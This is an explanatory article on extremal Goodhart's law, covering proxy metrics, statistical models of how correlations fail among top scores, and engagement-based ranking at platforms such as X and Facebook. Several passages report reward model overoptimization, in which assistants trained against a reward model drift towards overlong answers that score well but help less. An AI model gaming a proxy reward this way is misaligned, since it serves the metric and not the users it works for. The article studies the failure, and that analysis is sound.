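# Extremal Goodhart in deployed AI systems: when a metric stops tracking value at its highest scores

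## Proxies, goals and four ways a metric can fail

Extremal Goodhart is a failure that can occur when a system optimizes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers or users want. The proxy tracks the real aim well in ordinary cases, but the system selects the unusual cases with the highest scores, where the link between score and aim weakens or reverses. The name comes from Goodhart's law, a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. AI safety researchers treat extremal Goodhart as one of four ways a metric can break under optimization. It matters in practice for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or ads each person sees, and for chat assistants trained on users' approval.

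The goal, G, is what the operator or user of such a system wants. On a platform, it is value to the user. The proxy, M (for "metric"), is the measurable quantity the system optimizes in place of the goal.

### Why platforms optimize proxies

The operators of a video site want to show people videos they will be glad to have watched. They can't observe gladness directly, so they count clicks. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) groups this substitution with others, such as using test scores as a proxy for good teaching and arrests as a proxy for crime.

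Clicks are a sensible proxy for viewer satisfaction because people mostly click on things they want to see. YouTube, in its account of its recommendation system, calls a click a "strong indication" that the viewer will find the video satisfying. But the company learned in 2011 that a click does not mean the person watched the video. It gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise footage, finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match, then clicks on the next recommendation and finds another fan talking. Both clicks count the same as they would if the fan had found the highlights.

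Some platforms survey users directly, but a survey reaches only a tiny fraction of them. Behavioral data are many orders of magnitude more plentiful, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022). Most ranking therefore uses engagement, meaning what a user does with an item, such as clicking, replying, sharing or spending time watching. Engagement carries some information about value, but *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives ordinary examples of engagement that doesn't reflect it, such as replying in anger or clicking only to find out what an item is about. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes modern recommenders as trained on clicks, views and engagement, and argues that such data over-represent quick emotional reactions.

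An imperfect proxy does little damage while nobody acts on it. If a video site counts clicks but still lists its videos by upload date, flaws in the click count don't affect the order of the list. The damage depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a system selects or produces cases with high proxy scores. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models selection with a threshold c, where the system keeps only the cases whose proxy score M is at least c. When c is low, most cases pass and the pressure is weak. When c is so high that only one video in a thousand passes, the system selects only from the tail, the small share of cases with the highest proxy scores. Training can also move a chat assistant into the tail by changing what it writes, so that it produces answers that score higher than any its makers had collected.

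### Goodhart's remark and the four kinds

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks adopted money supply targets to control inflation, and each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relation to nominal incomes. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own recollection, adds that the breakdown seemed worst for the very measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The same account describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Many people now know the law in the later wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that a measure which becomes a target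 stops being a good measure.

Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy* that at least four mechanisms can cause this, and Manheim and Garrabrant then gave them simple formal models. The distinctions matter in practice because a remedy for one mechanism can be useless against another.

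Noise alone can cause regressional Goodhart. If the proxy M equals the goal G plus a random error, a case with a very high M probably has a high G and probably a positive error too, so selecting on the proxy raises the goal by less than it raises the proxy. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives an example from online advertising, with two ads that each have a true click rate of 0.5. A model independently predicts 0.6 or 0.4 for each ad with equal chance, so its predictions are right on average. The system then picks the ad with the higher prediction. Three times in four, at least one ad is predicted at 0.6, so the average prediction for the chosen ad is 0.55, although users still click half the time. Users don't see a worse ad, but the firm buying the space bids too much for it. The option with the highest score is still the best bet, but it is less good than its score suggests.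 *Goodhart Taxonomy* rates this kind as the most benign of the four and also the hardest to avoid.

In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy fails to move the goal because the proxy does not cause it. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Executives used query share and revenue to judge Bing's progress. The poor results raised both metrics because people who could not find what they wanted searched again, and the ads looked more relevant by comparison. Garrabrant's test is to compare cases where the proxy is high naturally with cases where someone has pushed it up. If the first are good and the second are not, the failure is causal.

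In adversarial Goodhart, other agents pursuing their own aims act on the proxy in ways that break its link to the goal. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024) gives the example of search engines that ranked pages by how well their content matched the query. Page owners had a reason to write pages that would match, so a close match became a weaker sign of relevance. Most people who cite Goodhart's law have in mind this kind of gaming by creators, the people and organizations who make what a platform ranks.

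### The extremal kind

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection moves cases into a region where the relation between proxy and goal differs from what people observed. It can occur with no opponent and with a noiseless proxy.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates extremal Goodhart with basketball. Across ordinary heights, taller people tend to play better. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A coach choosing from everyone in history by height alone would recruit him. Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, so the pattern among people of ordinary height was no guide to how he would play. In regressional Goodhart, by contrast, the coach picks a random seven-footer who is merely less skilled than a shorter star.

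Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal Goodhart. In the first, model insufficiency, a single relation holds everywhere, but the designers have approximated it with a simple rule that is accurate only in the range where they had observations. In machine learning this often happens through underfitting. Engineers fit a straight line or another low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in their data. Selecting for high scores on the fitted rule then leads to the region where those terms are large.

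Developers often train chat assistants against a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which longer answers are always better within the reward model's training data. The reward model may then learn that longer is better without limit, even though extra words stop helping at some length beyond that data. The paper reports the same problem in other experiments with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, where optimization produced very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

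A made-up example shows how a rule can fit ordinary data well and still fail at the extremes. Let L be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and let its true quality be L − L²/20. Quality is then 0.95 at 100 words and 1.8 at 200 words, so someone with data only up to 200 words could adopt the rule "quality equals L" and never be off by more than 0.2 in that range. But true quality peaks at 5 for a 1,000-word answer, where the rule predicts 10, and falls to zero at 2,000 words, where the rule predicts 20. The same formula determines true quality at every length, so the rule fails because it was always too simple, which the data up to 200 words could hardly show.

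The second form is regime change, in which the relation itself changes beyond some level of the proxy. Even a designer who has learned the correct relation for the observed range will go wrong past that level. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as a formula in two pieces:

G = M + x, where M ≤ a  
G = M + y, where M > a

The boundary is a, x is the gap between goal and proxy up to that boundary, and y is the gap above it. Suppose that a is 10, x is 0 and y is −5. A case that scores 10 is then worth 10, but a case that scores 12 is worth only 7. A system that maximizes the score therefore does worse at 12 than at 10, and it has to find a case scoring above 15 to do better than it would at the boundary. With fixed gaps like these, the goal drops once and then rises again with the score. The goal keeps falling only if y widens as the score rises. If y is 20 − 2M, for instance, G equals 20 − M above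 the boundary, so each additional point of proxy score lowers the goal by one point.

Their two examples involve wind. In the first, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for, so its highest readings go with more damage than the pattern at lower speeds would suggest. In the second, the measurements are accurate, but wind speed depends on height in one way within the atmospheric boundary layer, the air nearest the ground, and in another way above it, where different physics produces the wind. Someone could learn the lower relation perfectly and still be wrong higher up.

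The two forms can look identical to an engineer who has only ordinary data, but they differ in what would help. A richer model can sometimes recover a curve that a straight line missed, because the data already contain traces of the curve. But when behavior changes at a boundary, even careful analysis of observations from below it will not show what happens above it.

### What makes a deployed failure extremal

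Only some metric failures are extremal. Take a social network that ranks posts by the number of comments it expects them to attract. Its failure is extremal only if three conditions hold. First, among everyday posts, those with more comments must have been worth more to users. If they never were, the network chose a bad proxy. Second, the ranking must have moved what people see outside that everyday range, by promoting posts with huge comment threads that seldom appeared in the original data. Third, among those posts, additional comments must go with a smaller gain in value than they do among everyday posts, or with a loss. If users have instead grown tired of comment threads of every size, the relation has changed over time, and the failure is not due to the level of the proxy.

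The last condition is the hardest to establish, because noise alone also makes top-scoring cases fall short of expectations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* offers a partial way to tell the two apart. If the goal follows a normal distribution and the noise is independent of it and either normal or tightly bounded, the expected goal keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. In the paper's experiments, where a separate "gold" reward model scored the goal, the goal rose and then fell as optimization continued. The paper concludes that such noise was not the only cause, and that extremal Goodhart was probably the main one. The fall doesn't prove this, because independent noise can by itself make proxy and goal negatively correlated among the top scores if large errors are common enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application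 to value alignment*, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies it to general-purpose AI.

The timing of the failure makes it even harder to detect. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and warn that weak optimization may not reveal the breakdown. If a platform tests a mild version of a ranking change and its users are pleased, it may still have learned very little about how a stronger version would perform.

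Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four kinds of failure often occur together, and Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimization grows stronger, regressional failure tends to appear first, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial failure. The same symptom can belong to different kinds, depending on facts that nobody has checked. An assistant's long-windedness is an extremal failure if length improves an answer only up to a point, but a causal one if length never improved anything and good answers ran long only because they were informative. Opponents can also exploit the extremes, because a few cases with enormous scores are easier to manipulate than the whole population. For example, an uploader who puts a false promise in a thumbnail is gaming the click count. A system that ranks by clicks will then favor the thumbnails that draw the most, and for those videos a click may be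 a poorer sign of interest than it is for ordinary ones.

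## How a correlation can hold for most cases and fail at the top

A correlation computed over all cases mostly reflects ordinary ones, because most cases are ordinary. It can stay high even when the relation between proxy and goal weakens or reverses among the few cases with the highest scores. Three variants of a made-up example show how much that relation can differ at the top. A social network ranks posts by a proxy score M, and G is the value of a post to the user who sees it. The average post has a G of 0, and about two thirds of posts have a G between −1 and 1.

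### Normal noise

In the first variant, the textbook form of regressional Goodhart, M is G plus noise. G and the noise are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any score, so the expected G of a post is M/2. A post that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and a post that scores 4 is worth 2.

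Across all posts, the correlation between M and G is 1/√2, or 0.71. Among the top 1% (posts with M above 3.29), it is only about 0.30. Expected G nevertheless equals M/2 in this group, as it does everywhere else.

The correlation drops at the top because of range restriction, which weakens a correlation when we look only at a narrow band of cases. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Austrian medical schools, which admit students on an entrance examination alone. The schools can therefore compare examination scores with later success only for the students they admitted. Those students all scored well, so their scores differ little and the examination looks like a poor predictor. The psychologist Cyril Burt called judging an examination this way a "time-honoured fallacy", according to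 *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*.

Pfaffel and colleagues give the standard correction, which goes back to the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

ρ = r(S/s) / √(1 + r²(S²/s² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the selected cases and ρ the correlation among all cases. The standard deviation of M is s among the selected cases and S among all of them. To find out how far the correlation will fall, one can solve for r and write u for the ratio s/S:

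r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

In the example, the standard deviation of M is 1.41 over all posts and 0.44 in the top 1%, so u is 0.311. The numerator is 0.707 × 0.311, or 0.220. Since ρ² is 0.5, the denominator is √(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.097), or 0.741. Dividing gives a correlation of 0.30 in the top 1%, compared with 0.71 over all posts. The same calculation for the top 0.1% gives 0.25, so the correlation falls quickly at first and then very slowly.

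The network still has reason to select posts by score, because stricter selection raises their average value, though only half as much as it raises their average score. Posts in the top 1% have an average score of 3.77 and an average value of 1.88, and posts in the top 0.1% have an average value of 2.38. A low correlation among top-scoring cases is therefore weak evidence that a metric has stopped working.

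### A change of regime

The second variant keeps everything the same up to a score of 3. Beyond that, expected G falls by one for each further unit of M:

Expected G = M/2, where M ≤ 3  
Expected G = 4.5 − M, where M > 3

Individual posts scatter around these values just as widely as before. This is a regime change in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

Only 1.7% of posts score above 3, so the overall correlation barely changes, from 0.71 to 0.68. Within the top 1%, though, the correlation falls from 0.30 to −0.53, and the average value of a post falls from 1.88 to 0.73. The top 0.1% have an average value of −0.26, which is worse than that of posts picked at random. The network would do better with a looser cutoff, since the top 5% have an average value of 1.20.

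Thorndike's formula doesn't work here because it assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter throughout, and the line now bends at a score of 3. Applying the formula to the correlation of −0.53 in the top 1% gives an estimate of −0.89 for all posts, but the true figure is 0.68. Extrapolating upwards from scores below 3 also fails, because the two variants are identical there.

### Heavy-tailed noise

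The third variant goes back to M = G + noise at every score, with the noise again independent of G, but the noise is now heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. Its density at x is 2/(π(1 + x²)²). This noise is symmetric around zero, with a single peak there and a standard deviation of 1, so the overall correlation is still 0.71. But about one post in 620 now has an error above 5, compared with about one in 3.5 million under normal noise.

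The table gives the expected G of a post at several scores.

| Score M | Normal noise | Regime change above 3 | Heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3.0 | −1.5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | −5.5 | 0.42 |

With heavy-tailed noise, expected G peaks at about 1.5 near a score of 3 and then falls back towards the average of 0. At a very high score M, it is roughly 4/M. Among the top 1% of posts, the average value is 1.21 and the correlation between score and value is about −0.2. Among the top 0.1%, the average value is 0.53. Nothing about the posts or the scoring changes at a score of 3, although someone who saw only the rise and fall could easily suspect a change of regime.

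*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains the difference by comparing the probabilities of the combinations of value and error that produce a high score. Suppose a post scores 10. If value and error are both normally distributed, the probability of each falls so quickly with size that the most likely combination is 5 from value and 5 from error. This is about 70 billion times likelier than an average post with an error of 10. With the heavy-tailed noise, an average post with an error of 10 is about 18,000 times likelier than the even split, so a very high score mostly indicates a very large error.

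Statisticians worked out this effect and used it to handle outliers long before anyone connected it with Goodhart's law. According to *Bayesian Robustness Modeling* (2006), Bruno de Finetti first observed it in 1961, Dennis Lindley suggested in 1968 that heavy-tailed models would make conclusions less sensitive to outliers, and Philip Dawid worked out conditions for it in 1973. An analyst who assumes heavy-tailed errors will largely disregard an extreme reading, whereas the social network puts the post with the extreme reading at the top of the feed.

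### Why the goal stops at its average

In the heavy-tailed variant, expected G falls towards 0 but never below it, however high the score. Chambers and Healy, in *Updating Toward the Signal*, prove a general result that covers this case. If the goal G has a symmetric distribution, and the noise is symmetric, single-peaked and independent of G, then a score above the average never implies an expected G below its own average.

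The proof works by pairing opposite values. Suppose a post scores 10 and that values of +2 and −2 are equally common among posts. A value of +2 requires an error of 8, and −2 requires an error of 12. Because the error distribution has a single peak at zero, the smaller error is at least as likely as the larger one, so +2 is at least as likely as −2. The same holds for every such pair, so the post's expected value is at least 0. With heavy tails, the two errors become closer to equally likely as the score grows, so the expected value approaches 0.

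When the noise has two peaks instead of one, a high score can indicate a below-average case. In one of Chambers and Healy's examples, the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 2, and the noise is either −10 or +10. A score of 9 can then arise only from noise of +10 and a goal of −1, which is below the average of 0.

Most ranking systems, however, take everything above a cutoff rather than looking for an exact score. Independence alone then keeps the average goal from dropping below its unselected level, which *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets as an exercise. For an error of any given size, a minimum score means a minimum value for the goal. Setting a minimum can't lower an average, so the average goal is at least as high as before for every size of error, and therefore overall. In Chambers and Healy's example, the cases that score 9 or more have goals spread evenly from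 −1 to 2, with an average of 0.5.

If the noise depends on the goal, this protection disappears. Suppose a social network always scores good posts accurately, but scores a bad post worth −g either too high or too low by g² + g, with equal chance. The errors cancel out, so the score is right on average at every level of quality. But a post worth −10 has an even chance of scoring 100. If extreme values become exponentially rarer in both directions, posts worth −10 are vastly more common than posts worth 100, so nearly all the posts at the top of the ranking are terrible.

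### What the theorems assume

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the general version of this example, with M equal to G plus independent noise. They ask what happens to the correlation within the top share of cases as that share shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to about zero and strong if it becomes negative. Their results depend on the distributions:

- If goal and noise are both normal, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly and the expected goal keeps rising.
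- If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero beyond some cutoff. The expected goal then stays level, however much stricter the selection becomes.
- If the goal is uniform and the noise follows a power law, where the probability of large errors shrinks only as a power of their size, the correlation turns negative. The expected goal rises, drops sharply and returns to its unselected average.
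- If both follow power laws, the thicker tail wins. With a thicker tail on the goal, the correlation among top cases approaches 1. With a thicker tail on the noise, it turns negative.

The negative correlation arises because, under a power law, the higher the threshold an error has passed, the further beyond it the error is likely to be. Suppose the cutoff is 10 and the density of the error falls with the fourth power of its size. A case with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and its expected score if it passes is 14.5. A case with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and its expected score if it passes is 15. Among the cases that pass, the worse one therefore tends to score higher.

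El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb for how selective a system can safely be. They suggest that, with heavy-tailed noise, selecting a share of cases smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) may do more harm than good. For a correlation of 0.99 that share is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far from universal, however. For normal noise, they estimate that a correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about two cases in 100 billion. Even in their simulation with two power laws and very small noise, the reversal appears only at around one case in four million.

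When the noise is independent, strong Goodhart means that stricter selection loses earlier gains, but the result is still no worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this guarantee can fail without independence. They construct a case in which the noise has the same zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal, but has thicker tails where the goal is worse. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

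They also simulate a simple recommender whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations influence what a user asks for. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The algorithm that scores highest on the measure gives a satisfaction of 986, while the best available would give 56,539. They present this only as an illustration, but it shows how a measure can correlate well with satisfaction and still select a very poor algorithm when its errors come from a wrong model of the user.

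A set of definitions from 2025 uses some of the same words differently. It classifies cases mainly by what happens to the expected goal as the cutoff rises, and it doesn't assume independence. Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation goes to zero but the expected goal still goes to its maximum, or grows without limit if it has no maximum. It is weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if the expected goal goes to its minimum. By these definitions, the variant with normal noise is benign, the one with heavy-tailed noise is weak and the one with a change of regime is strong. The heavy-tailed variant would be strong under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's test, because its correlation turns negative.

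How common strong Goodhart is depends on the definition. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that it is plausibly the default under heavy optimization, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Heavy-tailed independent noise could be enough to produce it if the term means only a negative correlation. For the goal to fall without limit, either the errors must depend on the goal or the relationship between metric and goal must change, and showing either one takes a separate argument for each system.

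*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives conditions that cover whole families of distributions. Two of its theorems concern selection above a cutoff, and both assume that goal and noise are independent.

The first theorem gives three conditions under which strong selection achieves nothing, because the expected goal returns to its unselected average as the cutoff rises. First, the goal must have a finite average. Second, the noise must be subexponential, which is slightly stricter than being heavy-tailed. It means that when two independent errors have an enormous sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Third, the goal's tail must be thinner than the noise's by more than a factor proportional to the cutoff. The heavy-tailed variant meets all three conditions.

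The second theorem shows that the expected goal grows without limit as the cutoff rises if the noise has tails thinner than any exponential and the goal has a finite average but no upper limit. The variant with normal noise meets these conditions. The paper's other theorems concern a penalty developers use when training language models against a reward model.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses "catastrophic" to mean only that selection ends up no better than chance. In a comment on the piece, one of its authors compares the term to "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, where a model trained on a new task becomes no better than random at an old one.

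Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice, and they show that weaker assumptions can fail even when the noise has thin tails. In their counterexample, the goal is normally distributed. Cases with a goal between −1 and 1 get normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, and all other cases get none. The noise averages zero for every value of the goal. But at very high cutoffs, nearly all the cases that pass have a mediocre goal value and a large positive error, because an error of 10 is far more common than a goal of 10. The expected goal can't exceed about 1, whereas independent noise with equally thin tails would let it grow without limit.

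### Regressional or extremal?

Researchers disagree about which kind of Goodhart the heavy-tailed case is. It fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of regressional Goodhart, because selection favors noise as well as the goal. But their formula uses normal noise, under which the goal never falls as selection gets stronger. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explicitly treats heavy-tailed noise as regressional. Its author adds in a comment that they assumed independence for this reason, and that earlier papers had already formalized the extremal kind.

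Heavy-tailed noise does, however, count as extremal Goodhart if the term covers any case where the relation between score and expected goal is different at the top, because the slope changes from positive to negative at a score of about 3. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated a similar rise and fall as probably extremal.

Classifying by mechanism is more useful because the remedies differ. By mechanism, the heavy-tailed variant is regressional, because its failure comes from measurement error. Averaging several independent readings of the same post would make large errors rarer and raise the turning point. An analyst who knew the distribution of the noise could also calculate the turning point in advance. In the regime-change variant, an analyst with better measurements of M would only identify more reliably the posts that score above 3, whose value declines as the score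 rises.

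## How a ranking system reaches the highest-scoring content

The social network in the last examples had a score for every post and took the highest. Real feeds work in much the same way, but they compute a new score for each user. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the basic cycle. The system scores a large set of candidates, shows the top ones in descending order and logs how the user reacts. Those reactions become training data for the next version of the model.

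### From candidate pool to feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because in August 2026 it published the code that ranks its For You feed, including the weights (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*). The system first gathers a pool of candidate posts. According to X, some come from accounts the user follows and the rest from a search across the platform. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. The system selects 50 of them, because later checks may remove a few, and shows 35.

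For each candidate, a model predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of about sixty actions, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the ranking score, the number that determines the order of the feed:

Score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ

Here P₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, w₁ is its weight, and k is the number of actions. In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234. If the model gives one post a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, the post scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A second post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17, so it ranks higher even though the user is less than half as likely to like it. But if the second post also had a 0.1% chance of a report,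 its score would fall by 0.234 and it would rank below the first.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the formula applies its weights to the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, and doesn't count the likes or reports the post has already received. Many people missed this and divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the score.

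After computing the sum, the system adjusts the score in several ways. For example, it multiplies the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and it cuts the second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score. X also keeps changing the weights. According to Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, by early December 2026 a like counted for 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had risen from 43.2 in August to 55.72.

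Other platforms use similar formulas. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It reports that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms.

### Four levels of objective

The claim that a platform "maximizes clicks" can mean four different things, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish by the decision the metric is used for. One of the four involves a holdout, a random group of users whom the platform keeps on an older version for comparison.

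| Level | What the metric decides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Whether the company or a team is succeeding | Daily active users, revenue |
| Holdout comparison | Whether 6 to 12 months of changes have helped | Change in daily active users, impressions or quality |
| Launch decision | Whether to release a feature after a test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
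| Ranking weight | Which items a user sees, and in what order | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

A company can truthfully say it cares about retention (whether people keep coming back) while its ranking formula rewards clicks. The metric at each level is usually a proxy for the one above it, and even the company's goal is only a proxy for value to the user.

The link between levels is often weak. A platform might want the ranking weights that maximize long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate them. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a platform can try only a few of the possible combinations of weights. Past data give more precise estimates, but users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways the data don't record, which biases the estimates.

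The ranking formula also applies more optimization pressure than a launch test does. A launch test usually chooses between a new version and the current one, while the formula chooses from thousands of posts every time it builds a feed. Any flaw in the formula's metric therefore has far more chances to affect what gets chosen.

### How selection grows with the pool

If scores follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how far the best post is likely to lie above the average. John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general integral, which for the largest of n draws becomes:

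Expected maximum = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

The density of a single draw at x is φ(x), and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 draws are all lower. The factor n is there because any of the draws could be the largest.

The table applies this to two variants of the earlier example, in which the score M has a standard deviation of 1.41 and a post's expected value is M/2. In the last column, this relation changes above a score of 3, as before.

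| Posts in the pool | Best post, in standard deviations above the mean | Its average score | Its average value, normal noise | Its average value, regime change above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.08 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in the pool raises the expected top score by less than the one before. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a simple upper bound of √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean for a pool of n posts. Even this slow growth can push the top score past a point where the relationship between score and value changes. With such a regime change, the highest-scoring of 100 posts is worth nearly as much as the highest-scoring of 10, so a test on small pools would show little sign of a problem. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 is worth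 slightly less than a post picked at random.

A ranking system can start selecting higher-scoring content without any change to its formula. If a social network that had ranked only posts from friends started to include posts from strangers, the larger pool alone would push its selections further into the tail of the score distribution.

A feed shows more than one post, which makes the selection slightly less extreme. If X picks 50 posts from a pool of 3,000, and their scores are normally distributed, the selected posts average about 2.5 standard deviations above the pool's mean. However, the pool has already been filtered, because the search across the platform retrieves posts that look promising for that user. The posts in the feed are therefore more extreme relative to everything on the platform than 2.5 suggests.

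### Two gaps at the top

A high ranking score can overstate a post's value in two ways. The model may predict more engagement than the post gets, or the post may get the engagement without being worth much to the user. If a model predicts that 12% of viewers will click on a video and only 10% do, the prediction is two percentage points too high. If half of those who click then regret it, the clicks also overstate the video's value, and even a perfect prediction of clicks would not correct that.

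The first gap is the one in the earlier example of two ads with equal click rates. On a large real-world advertising dataset, Fan and colleagues found that, without correction, a modern neural network's predictions for the selected ads were consistently more than 3% off. Besides selection, another cause is that the network learns from ads that won past auctions but has to choose from a much larger set, including kinds of ad it has seldom or never shown.

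Their correction pulls every raw score towards the average by the same proportion. They estimate that proportion by retraining the model several times and measuring how much its predictions vary. The corrected scores give more accurate bids, but the ads stay in the same order. In a feed that adds up many predictions, correcting each one by a different amount could change the order, but the system would still be ranking by engagement.

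A platform can measure the first gap from its own logs by comparing predicted clicks with actual ones. It needs separate evidence of value, such as a survey, to measure the second. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 that used surveys asking whether posts were good for the world and whether they were bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially those in the top 1–2%, did worse than average on both questions. This is consistent with a weaker relation between score and value at the highest scores, although reach differs from a ranking score, and a post can be bad for the world and still please the person who sees it.

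Data on what users saw can also create an apparent gap. Suppose half of all posts are engaging and, independently, half are accurate, and a ranking system shows every post that is engaging, accurate or both. All the unengaging posts in the feed are then accurate, compared with only half of the engaging ones. An analyst using only the feed would conclude that engaging posts tend to be inaccurate. Cunningham and colleagues cite this kind of selection as a reason not to infer the relation between engagement and quality directly from a ranked feed, though workshop participants still thought there was often enough evidence that the relation was negative.

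### What retraining does to the distribution

When the system is retrained, it learns from users' reactions to its own choices, and the pool of posts no longer stays the same. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how small distortions can compound in this loop. Users can react only to what they see, so a missing click may mean that someone disliked a post or that the system never showed it to them. Items near the top get more attention whatever their merits, so the model may learn that they are more relevant. Users' tastes may also shift towards what they see, and creators move towards formats that have attracted high engagement.

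The whole distribution of scores could move quickly. Suppose the social network shows the top 10% of posts, which on average score about 2.5 points above the mean. Creators notice what gets shown, and the average score of their next posts moves a fifth of the way towards that of the posts shown, with the same spread as before. The average rises by half a point in each round. After six rounds it is about 3 points higher, so half of all new posts score above a level that only 1.7% reached at the start.

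If the relation between score and value changes at 3, the failure now affects ordinary posts as well as the top of the ranking. A looser cutoff would no longer avoid it, and an analyst who defined the tail as the top 1% of current posts would miss how far the average had moved. Retraining may make the problem harder to see. With more data on high-scoring posts, the model can predict engagement better, which narrows the first gap while the second grows.

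Showing users some posts that the model would not have chosen gives it data from outside its feedback loop. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a rule in X's August code that can lift one little-seen post by a small account to about fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed.

### Evidence that engagement is useful in the ordinary range

Platforms have good reasons to keep ranking by engagement despite these problems. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that turn off ranking for some users or withhold improvements to it. These experiments compare whole feeds, so they mostly measure how well engagement works as a metric for ordinary content.

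In February 2018 a Facebook researcher all but turned off ranking for 0.05% of users. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), which quotes the reporter Alex Kantrowitz, engagement dropped significantly, users hid 50% more posts, and posts from Facebook Groups rose to the top of the feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the feed was roughly chronological, and that time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Engagement would be expected to fall without a system built to raise it. The rise in hidden posts is better evidence about value, because hiding a post is a fairly direct sign that someone didn't want to see it. Facebook also earned more from advertising during the test, so revenue and users' satisfaction apparently moved in opposite directions.

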